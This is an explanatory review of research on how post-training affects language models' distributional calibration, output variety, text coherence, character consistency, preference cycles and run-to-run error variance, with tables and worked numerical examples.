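The divergence is zero when the model's distribution of answers matches people's. If 60 per cent of people say yes, a model that says yes 70 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.006 with natural logarithms. A model that always says yes matches the majority but leaves out the other 40 per cent, and its divergence is about 0.16.

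The table gives the results for GlobalOQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, and for draws from an urn whose description determines the right probabilities. The last column in each group of results is for models trained with the researchers' own method.

| Model | Survey, base | Survey, tuned | Survey, Spectrum | Urn, base | Urn, tuned | Urn, Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
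| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

Across seven datasets and three models, the tuned model was further from the target than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons, with Llama on the urn dataset the only exception. In a separate calibration test, the tuned Gemma and Qwen models had higher expected calibration error than their base versions on all five datasets, while tuned Llama had lower error than its base version on four of the five. Poor calibration is therefore common after post-training, but it depends on the training recipe and the task.

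The base models' scores slightly overstate their performance. The models assigned only about half of their probability to valid answers, and the researchers rescaled that half before comparing it with the target. Anyone simulating a survey by sampling from a base model would have to discard much of the output.

Spectrum Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning on tasks with many valid answers. The researchers collected more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, individual preferences, poems and random draws. Each training sequence usually begins with a description of the task, followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. Because the model cannot predict which of the valid outputs comes first, it can lower the loss only by spreading its probability across them in the right proportions.

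The resulting models assigned over 90 per cent of their probability to valid answers. They matched the target distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They also kept more variety than ordinary tuned models. In 100 attempts at tasks with many valid answers, the Spectrum version of Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers, compared with 6 for the ordinary tuned version.

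The researchers started from base models but also tried tuned ones. The average divergence was 0.069 either way, compared with 0.228 for the tuned models before this training. About 39,000 training sequences were enough, so ordinary post-training had probably left most of the models' information about human variety intact. The Spectrum models were less useful than the ordinary tuned versions. They scored lower on general capability tests, at about the level of base models, and often failed to follow requests such as "in five words".

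## Coherence of texts, characters and answers

A base model spreads probability over many continuations, which helps it represent many people, but a single writer has to choose one continuation and build on it. Whether post-training helps with this depends on what coherence means. A long text is coherent if it keeps to its topic and its later parts fit the earlier ones. A character is coherent if it stays recognisably the same person throughout a conversation. A set of answers or choices is coherent if they don't contradict one another. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might write a coherent essay in favour of banning homework and, when asked again, an equally coherent essay against it.

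A high coherence score can also mean very little. A text that repeats one sentence for a page never leaves its topic. A tale in which a boy helps three strangers and marries a princess holds together because it follows a formula, so it is weak evidence that its author could manage a complicated plot. A character who gives the same polite reply to everything is consistent but dull, and a convincing character can change, as when a coward becomes brave halfway through a book. A model that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically has perfectly consistent preferences. An increase in coherence is therefore more impressive when the model hasn't just narrowed what it writes.

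### Repetition and drift in base models

Base models tend to repeat themselves or drift off the subject in long texts, and the sampling method strongly affects which they do. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues described both faults in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), using OpenAI's base model GPT-2. When a program searched for the most probable continuation, GPT-2 often got stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition made the next more likely. When the program instead drew tokens from the full set of probabilities, the text drifted off the subject. Each unlikely token had a tiny chance of appearing, but there were so many of them that one came up fairly often.

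Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, p, and discards the rest. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. With p at 0.9, the program keeps the first three and rescales them to about 53, 32 and 16 per cent. With p at 0.7, it keeps only the first two.

One bad token matters more in a long text because the model continues from its own mistakes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, set out this argument (they are not the team behind *Index SLM*). If each token has an independent probability e of derailing the text, the chance that a text of ℓ tokens goes wrong somewhere is

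1 − (1 − e)^ℓ

If e is one in a thousand, this is about 10 per cent for 100 tokens and 63 per cent for 1,000. The real figure is probably higher, since a stray sentence about football makes another one more likely. Base models rely heavily on the most recent text. This helps them predict documents, because nearby words are usually the most informative, but it also makes it hard for them to recover from a digression.

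Base models ramble partly because of how researchers sample from them. Sampling from the full probability distributions of a base model and an RLHF model makes the base model look worse than it has to, while always taking the most probable token may send it into a loop.

### Shared outlines in tuned models

Li and colleagues also studied how tuned models keep long answers coherent. They collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base and tuned versions of Llama 2, with top-p set to 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the tuned one. These settings gave the two models similar variety in short runs of words, but the tuned model still reused long passages across its answers to the same prompt. On average, its most common run of ten words appeared in 60 per cent of its answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25 words, about a sentence.

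To see where these passages fell, the researchers aligned the answers with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They then looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same point in at least 20 of the 100 answers. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, the tuned model produced the same anchor spans in the same order in nearly every answer, with different wording in between, as if it were filling in an outline. The base model's answers showed no such outline. The tuned model's answers overlapped most near the beginning and the end, so answers that had diverged tended to converge again.

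When it continued its own text, the tuned model also gave its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 90 per cent, compared with well under 70 per cent for the base model. On text written by people, it was slightly less certain than the base model. The narrowing that other studies measure with the branching factor therefore seems to apply mainly to the tuned model's own writing.

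In exchange, the tuned models became worse at predicting what people write. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text, including news, encyclopaedia articles and even conversations with assistants. Further training on the same kind of text did not close the gap. Li and colleagues call all the tuned models RLHF models, although one family, Tülu 2, used DPO for its preference training.

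Li and colleagues propose that one cause explains both results. A writer who knows that the fourth paragraph will cover medical uses can prepare for it in the first. A model that produces one token at a time can do the same only if its own later choices are predictable. Anchor spans also limit the damage from a mistake, because a digression lasts only until the next span. But answers that all pass through the same spans will resemble one another. Predicting arbitrary documents instead requires the model to assign some probability to every plausible continuation. The researchers suggest that a model of a given size must therefore lose some of one ability to gain the other.

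This would explain why long texts might become more coherent and less varied at once, but the study did not measure the answers' coherence. The shared passages could be plain mode collapse with no useful function. One piece of evidence for planning was that a simple statistical model could predict the next few tokens from the tuned model's internal state better than from the base model's. But repetitive text is easier to predict even without planning. A stronger test would be to block an anchor span and check whether the rest of the answer loses its structure. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so the model may have learned the outlines from many SFT examples with the same layout.

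A long text may need an outline, but the outline can differ each time. A model could pick at random among fifty outlines in its first sentence and then follow that outline closely, so that each text would be coherent and the collection would still be varied. Current post-training seems to do the reverse, since Yang and colleagues found that it reduces choice most in the opening tokens. The loss of variety between answers therefore looks less inevitable than the loss of skill at predicting other people's text.

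### Prose that is hard to read

Readers may call a text incoherent when they mean that its sentences are hard to follow. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studies this problem by counting features that earlier research links to reading difficulty, such as rare word combinations, long distances between related words, three or more nouns in a row, and verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it". These counts don't measure whether a text stays on topic or contradicts itself.

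The study collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, though the two base models wrote only essays. All nine of the newer models, from families such as Claude and GPT-5.6, used rare word combinations more often than people did in comparable writing, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally need living ones. Most of the nine also exceeded the human level on several other features, at least in conversation.

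As a second comparison, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back to change the wording but keep the meaning. The difficult features usually became less common, so easier wording was available. But translation tends to make the phrasing of any text more ordinary, so the differences between models are more informative than the drop itself.

Within the Olmo family, this drop grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. That fits the idea that post-training makes prose harder to read, but it isn't evidence that RLHF does so, because the Olmo 3 recipe uses DPO. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B both showed little change. Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards compact language. As a first test, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for length, and it shifted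 toward shorter constructions, including kinds that the training had not covered. The problem may be reversible, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

### Holding a character

A tuned model might be expected to keep to its one well-practised character, the helpful assistant. The opposing view is that tuning leaves a model able to hold mainly that character, whereas a base model can hold many. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", janus, whose post that year began the argument about mode collapse, described a base model as something that can simulate any character its training text implies. Li and colleagues give a related warning that a model trained to pursue goals may no longer represent the full range of possible agents.

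The ability to hold many characters also makes it easier to slip out of one. A base model can infer who is speaking only from the text so far. Suppose that this text makes it 95 per cent likely that the speaker is a gruff sea captain, and the model then generates a line that some other speaker would be ten times as likely to say. The odds in favour of the captain fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, or about 66 per cent. After a second such line, they fall to about 16 per cent, so the model will probably continue as someone else. Real models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but one that predicts text well should behave roughly as if it did. A tuned model with a strong lean towards its own character would instead gradually make the captain sound like a customer-service agent.

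Some of the evidence fits that second pattern. In Mohammadi's tests, Llama 2's chat model kept returning to a few stock accounts and characters. The games that Shapira and colleagues studied come closer to testing whether a model can follow a character, and base models predicted the players better once a game had a history. But predicting a person from a true record is easier than playing one, because a model playing a role has to build on its own earlier lines, even when they are bad.

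Tuned models can adopt other preferences when asked. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to simulate American politicians. Each prompt began with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and asked the model to choose between two outcomes. The preferences of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A model that could express only its own values would not have produced this difference. However, each reply was a single letter, so the experiment did not test whether the model would stay in character over a conversation.

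The same study tested whether a model's preferences change in a long context. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions among software-engineering records and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the outcomes much as before. The values the models attached to seven outcomes hardly moved across ten points in the records. This suggests that distracting text has little effect on a model's preferences, but it is weaker evidence that they would hold if a user argued with the model for fifty turns, because the records put no such pressure on the model.

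None of these studies had a base model and its tuned version play the same character through a long conversation. A direct test would give both the same opening scene, adjust the sampling for each, and ask readers who don't know which model wrote the text to mark every line that is out of character. Without such a test, the claim that RLHF harms this kind of coherence may rest mostly on users' reports. These deserve some weight, because users hold longer and stranger conversations than the experiments include. But users who have only the finished product can't compare it with the base model, or tell whether a lapse came from RLHF, another stage of training, the company's hidden instructions, or a limit on how much of the conversation the model still receives.

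### Preferences without contradictions

Consistency of choices has a more exact definition. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, they should prefer tea to juice. If they choose the juice instead, their preferences form a cycle that no ranking of the three drinks can represent. If someone tossed a coin for each pair, their choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options.

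Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and usually asked each question ten times. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and their rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest. The researchers then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

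P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ²_x + σ²_y) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first about 76 per cent of the time. The closer these predictions are to the model's choices, the better a single set of values describes those choices. The fit improved steadily with scale. In open-ended questions, the largest models also named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time.

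The test of fit uses only which outcome a model chose more often in each comparison, so a model that followed a single ranking just 60 per cent of the time would pass perfectly. Someone who asked that model once about each pair among three outcomes would still get a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 24 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for coin flips. This matters most for the smaller models, since the larger ones chose more decisively.

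The study lists only chat models, so these results don't show how tuning affects consistency. The trend with size could come from pretraining, post-training or both. The paper does show that fine-tuning can change a model's preferences. SFT raised the agreement of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the majority vote of a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

Testing a base model in the same way would be difficult. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trains base models along five different paths, found that Qwen3-8B-Base chose the same answer option on about 95 to 100 per cent of questions before any post-training, probably because it tends to pick one letter whatever the options say. If researchers present each pair of outcomes in both orders and average the results, a model that always picks "A" appears indifferent between every pair. Mazeika and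 colleagues argue that this is the right reading for chat models because they fall back on one letter when they have no clear preference. Averaging did make those models' choices easier to fit. For a base model, apparent indifference could just as well mean that the format failed to bring out a preference.

Later studies cast some doubt on the link between capability and consistency. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), more capable models also had fewer cycles on a set of Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. On a set of work tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found that GPT-4o made consistent trade-offs in all six categories tested, while the more advanced GPT-5 did so in only three.

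A lack of cycles is also a fairly low standard. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that a model can avoid cycles among a fixed set of outcomes and still be inconsistent when the details vary. For example, the choices of one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, were predictable to a statistically significant degree in 99 per cent of tests but strictly monotonic in only 10 per cent. A monotonic preference never reverses as a quantity grows, so a model that prefers saving ten lives to some alternative should also prefer saving twenty. The study also found that reasoning helped most where instruction-tuned models were already partly consistent. It concludes that models inherit regularities from their training text and do not hold coherent values. If so, post-training may sharpen existing patterns more than it creates new ones.

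### Errors that change from run to run

A model can also contradict itself by answering the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a systematic part, the bias, and a part that varies between runs, the variance:

error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance, summed over all questions q:

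error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q)

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction. The main results use a version based on the KL divergence, but a version based on squared differences is easier to follow and gave similar results. The table applies the squared-difference version to four imaginary models that answer one question many times. The right answer is A.

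| Share of runs with answers A, B, C and D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 0, 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40, 60, 0, 0% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 90, 10, 0, 0% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model that is always wrong counts as perfectly coherent and the most accurate model as the least coherent. The measure describes the kind of error a model makes, not the number of errors, so this result isn't a flaw. But a lower score is not necessarily an improvement.

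Hägele and colleagues measured this in three commercial models from 2025 and in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at most questions. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions explain only part of this. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisier. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts.

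When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. It doesn't necessarily contradict the stable preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the models in that study had to reply at once with a single letter. A model could choose consistently in that format and still reach different conclusions after a long chain of reasoning.

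The study compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3 only on accuracy, so it doesn't show whether tuning makes errors more or less coherent. Hägele and colleagues do argue that a language model does not act as an optimiser before reinforcement learning and has to be trained to become one. This suggests that post-training could make behaviour more consistent, but low error-incoherence alone would not show this. Liu found that a tuned Qwen3 model was far more likely than its base version to give ten similar answers to the same question. Where those answers were wrong, the tuned model would score as more coherent just because it repeats itself. A fair comparison would therefore have to report bias and variance separately for both models.
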